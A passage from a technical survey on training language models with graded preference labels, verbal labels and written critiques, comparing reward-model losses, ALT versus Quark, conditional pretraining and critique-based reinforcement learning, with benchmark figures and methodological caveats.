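The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) measures how much each form of feedback helps a simple statistical model predict which answer most annotators preferred. It uses HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators compared each pair of answers, scored the strength of their preference, and explained it in writing. One annotator's choice alone supplied most of the information, and the score and the written explanation added only a little.

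This result is weak evidence about merging, because the prediction target is a single choice between two answers, and a comment about typos counts only as far as it helps predict the winner. When the survey's target was instead how strongly the annotator preferred one answer, the explanation added 0.89 bit beyond the choice and the annotators' direction of preference. Shuffling the explanations between annotators reduced this to about zero. Some of the 0.89 bit may come from phrases such as "slightly better" that repeat the score in words.

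### Keeping the strength of a preference

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's annotators for Llama 3 chose among four grades: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "marginally better". The developers then treated the top two grades as the same and dropped all pairs with the other two.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects three earlier ways to keep the grades, all of which modify the Bradley-Terry loss. In the table, g is the preferred answer's reward minus the other answer's, and σ is the logistic function. The last two columns apply to a pair with the strongest grade.

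| Method | Loss | Loss when g = 2 | Value of g with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | −log σ(g) | 0.13 | none, larger is always better |
| Margin, m = 3 | −log σ(g − m) | 1.31 | none, larger is always better |
| Scaled, m = 3 | −m × log σ(g) | 0.38 | none, larger is always better |
| Soft label, p = 0.95 | −p × log σ(g) − (1 − p) × log σ(−g) | 0.23 | 2.94 |

The margin loss, from Llama 2, stays high until the reward gap is well above the margin m. The scaled loss has the same effect as training the reward model on a strongly graded pair three times. The soft label sets a target for the gap. If p is 0.75 for a weaker grade, the target is 1.10, and training shrinks the gap if it exceeds that. The developer picks the numbers by hand in all three methods.

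*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the scaled loss and tested it on unusually well-matched data. Annotators rated each answer on a five-point scale and also compared the same answers in pairs, with three strengths of preference. The final dataset had 7,118 pairs. Ratings and comparisons mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in ratings and the strength of preference. But annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so the five-point scale had lost differences that they could see when they compared the answers directly.

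Wang and colleagues then trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The score is the average accuracy over four categories.

| Training of the reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
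| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |

The best model trained only on comparisons was about as good as the one trained on ratings, provided its loss used the strength of preference. The combined model was slightly better than either, which fits the idea that ratings include an absolute level that comparisons lose, while comparisons pick up small differences that ratings miss. Extrapolating the change between the rating model and the combined model brought the score to 94.1. These differences are small, and the benchmark was already close to its ceiling for models of that period.

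Wang and colleagues also filtered the data heavily. They kept the three most similar judgments of each pair, removed pairs where even those disagreed widely, and left out the 22% of samples whose average preference rounded to zero. The annotators' agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that gain came from removing pairs on which people disagreed, but disagreement can indicate how close two answers are.

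Liu, Pan and colleagues use such pairs by reading each label as the share of people who would prefer the first answer, so "slightly better" might mean 75% and "the same" 50%. They then train the reward model with the soft-label loss, assuming only that the labels are right on average. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first answer. With only two labels, annotators should choose "better" 80% of the time. With "the same" as a third option, they could choose "better" 60% of the time and "the same" 40%, which also averages 0.8. The variance of the label falls from 0.16 to 0.06, so each label is a less noisy measurement of the share who prefer the first answer.

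From this assumption they prove that finer labels never increase, and can reduce, a standard measure of how easily a model fits noise in its training data. The theorem improves a guarantee on the model's errors and does not ensure that any particular model gets better. Their experiments do show improvement. They treated a large reward model's predictions as the truth, generated labels of different fineness from them, and trained two small reward models. The accuracies on RewardBench, averaged over five runs, were:

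| Labels | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain comes from adding a third label, which is consistent with very fine scales adding little. But the labels were simulated and designed to be right on average. Human annotators' labels may be wrong on average, for instance if they call an answer "slightly better" when nearly everyone prefers it.

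In a second experiment, Liu, Pan and colleagues fixed the number of training pairs and varied how many were ties. Raising the share of ties from zero to 75% barely changed accuracy on RewardBench, which went from 76.6% to 77.5% for the Llama model and from 83.2% to 82.4% for the Gemma model. Ties are therefore useful training data, but when every pair was a tie, accuracy fell below 50%, because a reward model that gives every answer the same reward fits such data perfectly.

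### Learning where one grade ends and the next begins

Afsharrad and colleagues object that the earlier losses rely on hand-picked numbers and do not model how people choose a grade. The first objection applies to all three losses. The second is too strong for soft labels, since Liu, Pan and colleagues supply a probability model for them. Afsharrad and colleagues use *ordinal regression*, a statistical technique for predicting ordered categories, to learn the boundaries between grades from the data.

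The method places thresholds along the scale of reward gaps. With three strengths of preference in each direction and "about equal" in the middle, there are seven grades and six thresholds. Suppose training has put them at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. A gap of 2 lies between 1.5 and 3, so the most likely grade is "better", but the annotator's noise makes other grades possible. The probability of each grade is the difference between two values of the logistic function:

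P("better") = σ(3 − 2) − σ(1.5 − 2) = 0.73 − 0.38 = 0.35

In the same way, "much better" has a probability of 0.27, "slightly better" 0.20, "about equal" 0.11, and the three grades in favour of the other answer a combined 0.08. If the annotator chose "better", the loss is −log 0.35, or about 1.04. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the reward model and the thresholds together, so nobody has to decide how much stronger "much better" is than "slightly better".

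Afsharrad and colleagues prove two results about the method. The first is that if a reward model already places every training pair between the right thresholds, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. Training would therefore scale them up without limit, so they add a penalty on large thresholds. The second is that if annotators use the grades symmetrically, so that "A is much better than B" requires as large a reward gap as "B is much better than A", the thresholds must be symmetric around zero, which leaves only three to learn.

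The experiments covered three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two datasets with human grades, and two benchmarks, for twelve comparisons in total. The symmetric version had the best overall score in seven. A variant that penalises the gap for being on the wrong side of any threshold scored best in one, and older methods scored best in the other four. Averaged over all twelve, the symmetric version scored 71.1%, compared with 69.4% for the scaled loss, 69.1% for the margin loss and 66.8% for soft labels. This advantage is modest, and each result comes from a single random seed.

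The symmetric version usually beat the one with six free thresholds, which Afsharrad and colleagues take as evidence that human preferences are symmetric. The symmetric version may also just be easier to train.

With one base model, the ordinal method also made fewer errors on RewardBench than plain Bradley-Terry, 282 compared with 433. The average size of an error, measured as the reward gap in favour of the worse answer, fell by 87%, from 3.83 to 0.50. The lower number of errors is a real improvement, but the drop in their size is harder to interpret. The penalty on thresholds also holds down the overall scale of the rewards, so gaps on correctly ranked pairs may have shrunk too. GRPO would remove any such difference in scale anyway.

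The ordinal model can also predict the grade itself. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Fitting thresholds afterwards to reward models trained with the older losses put at most 48.7% of predictions within one grade. Training with those losses had evidently distorted the gaps in a way that thresholds could not correct. This is expected from the data-processing inequality if the rewards no longer contained the information.

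Afsharrad and colleagues deliberately corrupted the training labels. Moving every label by one grade hardly changed the results, because the thresholds can move with the labels and most of the order survives. The RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. Replacing labels at random destroys information, but the reward model tolerated this for a quarter of the labels and still learned something useful when half were replaced.

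## Do short verbal labels train better than numbers made from the same judgments?

Verbal labels made from scores contain no more information than the scores, but a policy may still learn more from the labels because it has already learned what the words mean. The closest test of this is in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, a July 2024 paper whose largest model had 6 billion parameters. It mainly compares its method, ALT ("alignment with textual feedback"), with Quark, which uses new symbols instead of words.

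In theory, both methods should lead to the same policy, because the ideal policy depends on how often each answer gets the target label, and that frequency is the same whether the label for the top fifth is "Excellent" or a new symbol. If words do better, either they help the policy get closer to the ideal with limited training, or the two runs differed in some other way.

### Words against new symbols

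In the first experiment, GPT-2 large, an older OpenAI model, was trained to continue snippets of text without becoming toxic. The reward came from Perspective API, a Google tool that rates how rude or disrespectful a text is. The labels ranged from "Lowest Toxicity" to "Maximum Toxicity" (the set from "very toxic" to "nontoxic" only illustrated the method). The model wrote 25 continuations for each test prompt. The main measure is the toxicity score of the most toxic continuation, averaged over prompts. It was 0.527 before training.

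| Model | Average toxicity of the worst continuation | Chance that at least one of 25 is toxic | Version of the toxicity tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | early 2022 |
| Quark, original score | 0.196 | 0.035 | early 2022 |
| Quark, rescored | 0.148 | 0.018 | late 2023 |
| ALT | 0.082 | 0.004 | late 2023 |

ALT's toxicity figure is 45% lower than Quark's rescored figure, and its text was about equally fluent. The two Quark rows describe the same trained model, scored before and after Google updated the tool. The update alone lowered Quark's figure by a quarter. The PPO figure comes from Lu and colleagues, who used the 2022 version, and nobody rescored it. The paper's claim that ALT reduces toxicity by 62% compared with PPO therefore compares scores from two versions of the tool. If rescoring lowered PPO's figure by the same proportion as Quark's, it would be about 0.165, and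 the reduction would be 50%.

Even after rescoring, some of the gap may exist because Quark was trained with the 2022 version of the tool, while ALT was trained with the version later used to grade both. On a second set of prompts, from a creative writing forum, the paper reports 0.113 for ALT and 0.193 for Quark. This Quark figure is identical to the one from 2022, so it may not have been rescored.

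It is also unclear how much of the difference a reader would notice. Lu and colleagues asked people to compare Quark's continuations with PPO's on the first set of prompts. The raters found Quark's less toxic in 12% of pairs and more toxic in another 12%, although Quark's scored as slightly less toxic on the tool. The gap between ALT and Quark is larger, but it was measured only with the tool.

The second experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts, is cleaner because the same team trained both versions. Both started from a 6-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate human-written summaries and used the same reward model. One version labeled the five quantiles with words from "Excellent" to "Horrible", and the other used five symbols that the team added to the vocabulary. For the Quark baseline, the team ranked each post's summaries separately, which they found crucial, instead of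 ranking samples from all prompts together as the original algorithm does.

GPT-4 then compared the summaries with those of a publicly available PPO model on 1,000 Reddit posts and 100 news articles. A win rate of 0.50 means GPT-4 preferred the two sets of summaries equally often. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model, here the starting model, predicts a text, so a low value means the text is predictable.

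| | PPO | Quark (new symbols) | ALT (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts used in training | 116,000 | 19,000 | 19,000 |
| Average reward-model score | 3.38 | 3.52 | 3.58 |
| Win rate against PPO, Reddit posts | – | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Win rate against PPO, news articles | – | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Perplexity | 2.29 | 1.82 | 2.20 |

With 1,000 posts, the gap between 0.36 and 0.50 is too large to come from the choice of posts. The gap on news articles could easily be due to chance. ALT also reached a given reward score in fewer rounds than Quark.

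The two versions differ much more in GPT-4's evaluations, which favor ALT, than in the reward they were trained on. The starting model's reward was 2.89, and training added 0.63 with symbols and 0.69 with words. Repetition and copying in Quark's summaries may help explain GPT-4's preference. Such text is very predictable, and Quark's perplexity is lower than the starting model's 1.96. The paper's examples include a Quark summary that loops on one phrase and another that copies sentences from the post until it breaks off.

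"Excellent" may have worked better than a new symbol because it drew on what the model already knew about good writing, including qualities that the reward model measures poorly. Alternatively, the new symbols may have made the model's writing worse. A language model represents every token by an *embedding*, a list of numbers that it adjusts during training. A newly added symbol starts with an untrained embedding, and placing it in front of every prompt may disturb the model. In that case, words would do better only because they are familiar, and an unrelated word such as "Tuesday" might have worked as well as "Excellent". The experiment didn't test unrelated words, so it can't separate the two explanations. The labels also differed in length, since a phrase such as "Lowest Toxicity" takes up several tokens and each Quark symbol takes up one.

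The comparison with PPO shows even less about the effect of using words, because the update rule and most of the training set-up changed too. ALT matched PPO with about a sixth of the posts, but it generated 96 summaries of each, so the reward model had to score about 1.8 million summaries. This helps when posts are scarce, but not necessarily when judgments or computing time are. PPO's summaries were 46% longer on average, and GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher, so the tie may understate ALT's quality.

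### Phrases against digits

Digits avoid the problem of untrained embeddings because the model has already learned embeddings for them. The paper's third experiment compares digits with verbal labels on a dialogue task, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model. GPT-3.5 assigned each answer one of four labels. One run used these labels directly, and the other used strings with two digits that code produced from the labels. The best label, for example, became "harmful:0,helpful:2".

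| Phrase | Digit for harm | Digit for help |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmless and very helpful" | 0 | 2 |
| "Harmless and helpful" | 0 | 1 |
| "Harmless and not helpful" | 0 | 0 |
| "Harmful" | 1 | 0 |

The digit format imitates SteerLM, a method from Nvidia that conditions a model on numeric ratings of several attributes. Converting GPT-3.5's verbal labels to digits afterwards was a good choice, because asking it for digits directly might have changed its judgments. The judge, the update rule and the information in the labels were the same in both runs.

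After 20 rounds of training with phrases, the model gave 49% more answers that GPT-3.5 rated "Harmless and very helpful" and 50% fewer harmful ones. With digits, the number of harmful answers fell nearly as much, but the number of helpful answers did not rise. The model became less harmful by becoming less helpful, for example by refusing to answer or changing the subject.

This is the best evidence in the paper that wording matters, but it comes from only one digit format. The string "helpful:2" doesn't show that 2 is the highest grade, and a model trained on many ratings out of 5 or 10 might treat it as a low one. The string for the best answers also begins with "harmful", and a small model may respond to that word more than to the zero after it. "Helpfulness: 2 out of 2" would have been a fairer test.

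The digit run may also have gone wrong for reasons unrelated to the labels. Its perplexity became very large, while the phrase run stayed close to the starting model. Neither run had a KL penalty, which might have kept the digit run close to the starting model too. The result doesn't apply to SteerLM itself, which learns its ratings from human annotations and trains mostly on existing answers.

A further check raises doubts about how much the final model used the phrases. With "Harmless and very helpful" in the prompt, 65.1% of its answers earned that label and 11.6% were harmful. With "Harmful" in the prompt, the figures were 60.0% and 15.1%. Luo and colleagues' policy responded far more strongly to a switch from positive to negative feedback. The ALT paper attributes the small effect to training with a single target label. The judge, GPT-3.5, may also be responsible. It sometimes labelled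 an answer as harmful because the user's question was harmful, even when the model had dodged it, and such labels teach the policy little about how to answer.

All of these models were small even in 2024. Larger models have probably learned more about both the meaning of "excellent" and rating scales, so the advantage of words over digits could grow or disappear. A limited search found no replication from 2025 or 2026 that compares words, digits and arbitrary tokens on current models. The closest recent work, *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), uses word labels from "low" to "high" on models with up to 12 billion parameters, but compares them with critiques and unlabelled text.

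### When the judge wrote freely

ALT failed in another run on the Reddit posts, in which GPT-3.5 replaced the reward model and commented on each summary in its own words. After six rounds, the policy's win rate was 0.33 against PPO and 0.51 against the starting model, so training had barely improved it. The reward-model score fell slightly, from 2.89 to 2.82.

The paper suggests that the judge was unreliable, since GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary. The formula for the ideal policy supports this explanation. If a good summary and a bad one are equally likely to receive the target comment, conditioning on that comment doesn't change their relative probabilities, and the ideal policy is the starting model. A win rate of 0.51 against the starting model is what one would expect from training with such a judge.

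GPT-3.5 was more consistent when it had to choose from a fixed list, because it then answered the same question every time. This is one practical argument for short labels. But the successful run with a list used dialogue, not summaries, and the successful run on summaries used a different judge. The failure with critiques therefore doesn't show that they are a worse training signal than labels, and Luo and colleagues later trained models successfully on critiques.

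### Labels with no prior meaning

Pretraining experiments by Korbak and colleagues suggest that markers can do better than numbers even when they start without any meaning, so the benefit of labels doesn't come only from the ordinary meaning of words. They trained models with 124 million parameters from random weights, so the good and bad markers meant nothing at the start.

The three tasks were avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information such as names and phone numbers, and writing Python code that follows the language's official style guide. Automatic tools scored every sentence or line of the training data, and conditional training turned each score into one of the two markers. Putting a marker before each sentence or line worked much better than putting one before the whole document.

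Two competing methods used the score as a number. *Reward-weighted regression* imitates all of the text, but multiplies the loss on each sentence by a weight:

weight = exp(score / β)

The constant β controls how strongly the score affects a sentence's weight. In the toxicity task, the score is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic. With β at 0.5, a sentence with zero probability of being toxic has a weight of 1, and one that is certain to be toxic has a weight of 0.14. *Advantage-weighted regression* first subtracts the model's own prediction from the score, so a sentence gets a high weight if it scores higher than predicted.

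Both weighting methods produced only slightly less unwanted content than ordinary training, and they substantially reduced the models' general ability, which Korbak and colleagues estimated from how closely each model's output distribution matched that of the much larger GPT-3. Conditional training reduced unwanted content by up to a factor of ten. It was also the only method that achieved one of the best available trade-offs between avoiding unwanted content and preserving general ability on all three tasks.

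The markers therefore outperformed the weights even though each marker carried at most one bit, while the weights used the full score. The markers also had no meaning as words that could have helped. The difference must come from how training used the judgment. Weighting probably does worse because it still trains the model to imitate bad text, only less strongly, and gives it no signal at generation time that this text is unwanted. With markers, the model can learn from all of the text at full strength and keep the bad text separate.

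Filtering, which discards documents with low average scores and trains repeatedly on the rest, performed surprisingly well even though it gives the model neither a label nor a number. It came first or second at reducing unwanted content on every task, and it beat conditional training on code style. But it caused a large loss of general ability on two of the three tasks. Much of the reduction in unwanted content may therefore come from not imitating bad text, and the markers may add to this by letting the model still learn from that text.

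In another exception, both weighting methods matched or beat conditional training on a test of whether the generated Python code works. When another language model searched for prompts that provoke toxic text, the most robust method was *unlikelihood training*, which directly lowers the probability of tokens in bad sentences, but it did much worse on the other two tasks.

These results do not show that markers beat the usual scalar rewards. Weighted regression only imitates answers, with positive weights, whereas PPO and GRPO also make worse-than-average answers less likely. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a later training stage, but left it out because it was not competitive with the imitation methods. The differences were small where Lu and colleagues compared Quark's symbols with PPO. For example, GPT-2 gave negative prompts a positive continuation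 46.6% of the time with Quark and 43.1% with PPO.

### Praise as evidence about the goal

Researchers debated how a learner should interpret "good" and "bad" well before they trained language models on such labels. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues treated each piece of praise or punishment as evidence about what the trainer wants. They argued that such feedback is not a numeric reward.

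In their experiments, volunteers taught an animated dog to chase rats out of a field. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of twelve places, the dog ran in one of four directions, and the volunteer could reward it, punish it or do nothing. Their algorithm assumes that the trainer misjudges a move with probability ε, and stays silent after an apparently right move with probability μ:

P(praise | right move) = (1 − ε)(1 − μ)

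P(praise | wrong move) = ε(1 − μ)

Loftin and colleagues set ε to 0.2 in their simulations, which makes praise four times as likely after a right move as after a wrong one. Suppose all four directions are equally plausible at first and the dog runs left. One word of praise raises the probability that left is right from 25% to 57%, and a second raises it to 84%. The ideal policy of conditional training also follows from Bayes's rule, but conditional training learns the judge's behavior from examples, while Loftin and colleagues specify it themselves.

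They compared the categorical method with two algorithms that count praise as +1 and punishment as −1 and pick the move with the highest expected reward. The dog learned the right response to all twelve positions in 53% of sessions with the categorical method, and in 17% and 19% with the numeric ones.

Some of this gap may come from how the algorithms handled repeated button presses. If a volunteer pressed a button several times after one move, the numeric algorithms added up the presses, but the categorical one used only the last. Using only the last press lets a volunteer correct a mistake at once, and a numeric algorithm could use the same rule.

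The second experiment shows that even a learner that treats feedback as a category can miss information if it misunderstands how the trainer gives it. Many volunteer trainers praised correct moves and stayed silent after wrong ones. The first algorithm assumed that silence was equally likely after both, so it learned nothing from silence. Suppose a trainer stays silent after 10% of moves that look correct and 90% of moves that look wrong. With the same error rate, silence has a 26% chance after a correct move and a 74% chance after a wrong one, so a single silence lowers the probability that left is correct from 25% to about 10%. A version of the algorithm that inferred the trainer's habits reached full accuracy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the original.

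The original algorithm had reached 53% in the first experiment. Loftin and colleagues attribute the drop to a larger share of experienced dog trainers among the volunteers, who were more likely to teach through praise alone. Judges' habits do vary a lot between groups. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), volunteers relied mainly on praise in 125 of 227 sessions. Paid online workers who trained the same cartoon dog did so in only 25 of 178 sessions, and used both praise and punishment in nearly all the rest.

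The categorical method also cannot represent one right move as better than another, so it treats "good" and "Great!" the same. Loftin and colleagues suggest that a learner could treat stronger praise as more certain evidence, but they doubt that people's emphasis reliably tracks the value of an action, since it may just reflect frustration. Their volunteers could give only one level of praise and one of punishment, so the experiments support reading two labels as evidence but don't show whether five verbal grades would beat a five-point scale.

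*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), a later paper by some of the same researchers, showed that people's feedback on an action depends on how the learner currently behaves. This is another problem with treating praise as a fixed reward. A trainer might praise a beginner's first decent attempt and ignore the same attempt a week later. A learner that averages its rewards would then lower its estimate of the action's value.

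MacGlashan and colleagues designed an actor-critic reinforcement learning algorithm, related to PPO, that allows for feedback that depends on the learner's current behaviour. They used it to teach several behaviours to a physical robot. GRPO's advantage likewise compares an answer with what the policy currently writes. Converting praise into a number may therefore do little harm, as long as training treats the number as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour and not as a permanent value of the action.

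## When does a written critique teach more than a label or a score?

A judge who writes a critique can name the mistake, point to where it happened and suggest a repair, none of which fits in a short label or a score. Yet ALT gained almost nothing from free-form comments, probably because its judge contradicted itself. Later experiments with more reliable judges found that critiques can help a great deal, but the gain depends heavily on how training uses the text.

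### Critiques in place of rewards

Luo and colleagues compared training on critiques with training on scores from the same judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. For each answer to a maths problem, the judge wrote a casual comment like one a user might leave, then a more precise critique in the style of a professional reviewer, then a score. Conditional training used the reviewer-style critiques, and GRPO used the scores.

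The offline stage of conditional training uses only the starting model's answers, and the online stage uses the policy's own new ones.

| Training | Signal | Average accuracy on five maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.0% |
| Conditional training, offline stage only | critiques | 28.8% |
| Filtering | right or wrong | 30.4% |
| Filtering, then GRPO | right or wrong, then scores | 37.1% |
| GRPO | scores | 38.4% |
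| Conditional training, both stages | critiques | 38.7% |

Conditional training and GRPO ended 0.3 points apart, which is a tie because two of the five tests have only 30 problems each, and solving one more of these in every run would raise the average by 0.67 points. On three tests of more general reasoning, conditional training averaged 47.8% and filtering followed by GRPO averaged 47.5%.

In offline training, filtering did slightly better than critiques. The filter could check solutions against the known answers and discard every wrong one. The policy trained on critiques learned from both right and wrong solutions and relied on the judge's assessment of them.

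The tie with GRPO also depends on the training settings. The 38.7% comes from the best of seven configurations, and the default reached 35.3%. When Luo and colleagues replaced the reviewer-style critiques with casual comments in the default configuration, accuracy fell 2.5 points to 32.8%, still well above the untrained model. Collecting answers to more prompts in each round made a larger difference than the style of the feedback.

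This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of words, because the update rule differs too. The method also used some numbers and known answers. Luo and colleagues used correctness to select one right and one wrong solution per problem for the offline stage, and the judge's scores to build the pool of praise that served as target critiques.

Conditional training clearly adds control. Luo and colleagues put four different critiques in the prompt and tested the same policy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

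| Target critique | Accuracy | Answers containing code | Length, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 22.7% | 1.0 |
| Incoherent, incomplete and unfocused | 17.1% | 55.6% | 2.4 |
| Correct, but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 1.2 |
| Correct and clear, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 1.1 |

The policy learned this behaviour from the critiques. When given the same four texts, Alibaba's instruction-trained version of the model stayed between 76% and 78% accuracy and never wrote code.

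The control is imprecise, though. The critique about superfluous code lowered accuracy by almost 15 points compared with plain praise, even though it also describes the answer as correct. If the judge had given that critique only to correct answers, an ideal policy conditioned on it would have written only correct answers. Either the judge sometimes approved wrong solutions, or the policy had learned to associate code with weak work. The second explanation is plausible because code also appeared in more than half of the answers under the wholly negative critique.

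### Critiques against five labels

Cui and colleagues compared critiques with labels directly. Their method, Introspective Training, applies conditional training to documents in a training corpus instead of to the policy's own answers. A judge model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rates each document for writing style, expertise, educational value, factual density and efficiency. It then gives an overall grade from 1 to 5 and writes a critique of one or two sentences. For training, the researchers put either the critique or a label for the grade, from "low" to "high", in front of the document.

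The main comparison used a 7.5-billion-parameter model already trained on 95 billion tokens. It then trained on about 106 billion tokens of mixed text, in which only two collections of maths and code carried labels or critiques. The version trained on labels averaged 53.1 over eight benchmarks, and the version trained on critiques averaged 55.7. Cui and colleagues conclude that critiques are 2.6 points better.

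Their other results make this conclusion doubtful. They tested each model by trying several prefixes in front of the benchmark questions and keeping the best one. They had five labels to choose from, but 50 critiques. The ordinary model had trained on the same text without annotations. They tested it with both sets of prefixes, so it has one score with the best label and another with the best critique.

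| Prefixes available in testing | Ordinary training | Training with matching annotations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five labels, or none | 46.8 | 53.1 | 6.3 |
| Fifty critiques, or none | 49.6 | 55.7 | 6.1 |

Giving the ordinary model critiques to choose from raised its score by 2.8 points, even though it had never trained on a critique. This gain is about as large as the lead of critiques over labels. Compared with the matching baseline, training on critiques raised the score no more than training on labels did.

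The lead also comes mostly from one benchmark. Critiques scored 18.3 points higher than labels on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but averaged only 0.4 points higher across the other seven benchmarks. On MATH, which has harder problems, critiques scored 5.1 points lower than labels and 2.2 points lower than the ordinary model with a critique in its prompt. GSM8K may also be unusually sensitive to how the annotations are set up, because the training text included GSM8K's own practice problems. When Cui and colleagues labelled every document instead of only the maths and code, the GSM8K score reached 68.5, compared with 59.5 for critiques.

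They also trained separate models on maths alone and code alone. For each test, the table gives the score with the best of the five labels. The models trained on critiques again had more prefixes available, 27 for maths and 23 for code.

| Test | Ordinary training | Labels | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.9 | 52.1 | 46.8 |
| MATH | 38.9 | 49.0 | 46.1 |
| HumanEval (code) | 35.7 | 44.8 | 45.9 |
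| MBPP (code) | 49.6 | 60.6 | 47.5 |

Labels did best in three of the four tests. The experiments are good evidence that a model learns more from text when the text comes with an indication of its quality, and weak evidence that this indication needs to be a critique. Cui and colleagues did not test numerals, so it is unclear whether "high" works better than 5. They also did not vary the number of labels or the length of the critiques.

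Labels improved on ordinary training at several stages. In a model trained from scratch, labels raised the average from 43.1 to 48.7. In a 12-billion-parameter model already trained on 12 trillion tokens, further training on code brought the HumanEval score to 65.8 with labels and 55.2 without. The gains were smaller, between 0.8 and 1.7 points, when the model was trained on curated example conversations, which vary less in quality.

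Labelling weak text also worked better than discarding it. Models trained only on the top grade of maths documents eventually got worse with more training, while models that also trained on labelled lower-grade documents kept improving. Korbak and colleagues similarly found that marking text as good or bad worked better than filtering out the bad text.

### Turning advice into a better first answer

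Conditional training uses a critique as a description of the answer it accompanies, but a critique can also serve as advice for a second attempt. Several methods from 2026 have the policy answer again with the critique in its context, and still use a scalar reward to check whether the second answer is better.

The difficulty is that users want a good answer the first time, when there is no critique to read. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that running GRPO over both attempts mainly teaches the policy to make good use of critiques, and usually does little for the first answer. They propose two remedies. The first is *self-distillation*, in which the policy learns to give its revised answer straight away:

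1. The policy answers a problem, and the judge writes a critique.
2. The policy reads the problem, its answer and the critique, and writes a revised answer.
3. Training makes the revised answer more or less probable as a reply to the problem alone, with no critique in the prompt.

The size of the update depends on how much the revision improves on the policy's usual first attempt:

advantage = reward of the revised answer − average reward of the first answers

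Suppose one of four first answers is right, and all four revisions are right. The average reward of the first answers is 0.25, so with that as the baseline, each revision has an advantage of +0.75. Ordinary GRPO would instead use the average reward of the revisions, which is 1. Every advantage would then be zero, and the policy would learn nothing when the critiques worked best. Using the first answers as the baseline also gave better results in the experiments.

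Their other remedy, *feedback prediction*, trains the policy to write the judge's critique itself. It adds this loss, with a weight, to the usual reinforcement learning over both attempts:

loss = −log P(critique | problem, answer)

The argument for training on critiques is that they help with hard problems. If the policy solves a problem once in a thousand tries, it needs about a thousand samples before the reward gives any useful signal, but every failure comes with a critique. A model that can predict critiques can also criticise and revise its own answers at inference time. This raised accuracy further, though the benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

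Song and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with critiques from the much larger Qwen3-235B. The table scores the model's first answer, given without any critique. In the Knights and Knaves puzzles, the solver works out who is lying. LitBench tests story writing, scored from 1 to 10. The two MATH500 rows are for models trained on different problems.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with critiques | Self-distillation | Feedback prediction |
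|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, first training set | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, second training set | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Critiques lead to very large improvements on puzzles. In some cases, a policy trained on reward alone kept making the same mistake, such as declaring every problem impossible, until a critique pointed out the error. The improvements in maths are real but much smaller.

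The judge had about thirty times as many parameters as the policy, so part of the benefit may be knowledge that the smaller model gained from the larger one's critiques. A score from the same judge could not have conveyed that knowledge. This advantage of critiques may shrink when the policy is already among the strongest models and no better judge exists.

Song and colleagues also compared critiques with labels by replacing each critique with a single sentence stating whether the policy's previous answer was correct, while keeping the reward and the self-distillation. Accuracy was clearly lower with the labels, on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. The label "incorrect" indicates only that the policy should try something else. A larger set of labels, including ones such as "arithmetic error" or "misread the question", might have closed part of the gap, but the experiment used only two.

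Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *More Than a Score*, where they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict what an Amazon customer will buy next. A simulated customer rated and reviewed each suggestion, the model revised it, and GRPO trained the model on both the original and revised suggestions. When the feedback was only "I like it" or "I do not like it", the model did about as well as with no verbal feedback.

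### When every answer fails

When every answer in a group fails, GRPO alone provides no training signal, but a critique can restore that signal if it leads to one good revision. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in GOLF, a method built around feedback on a whole group of attempts.

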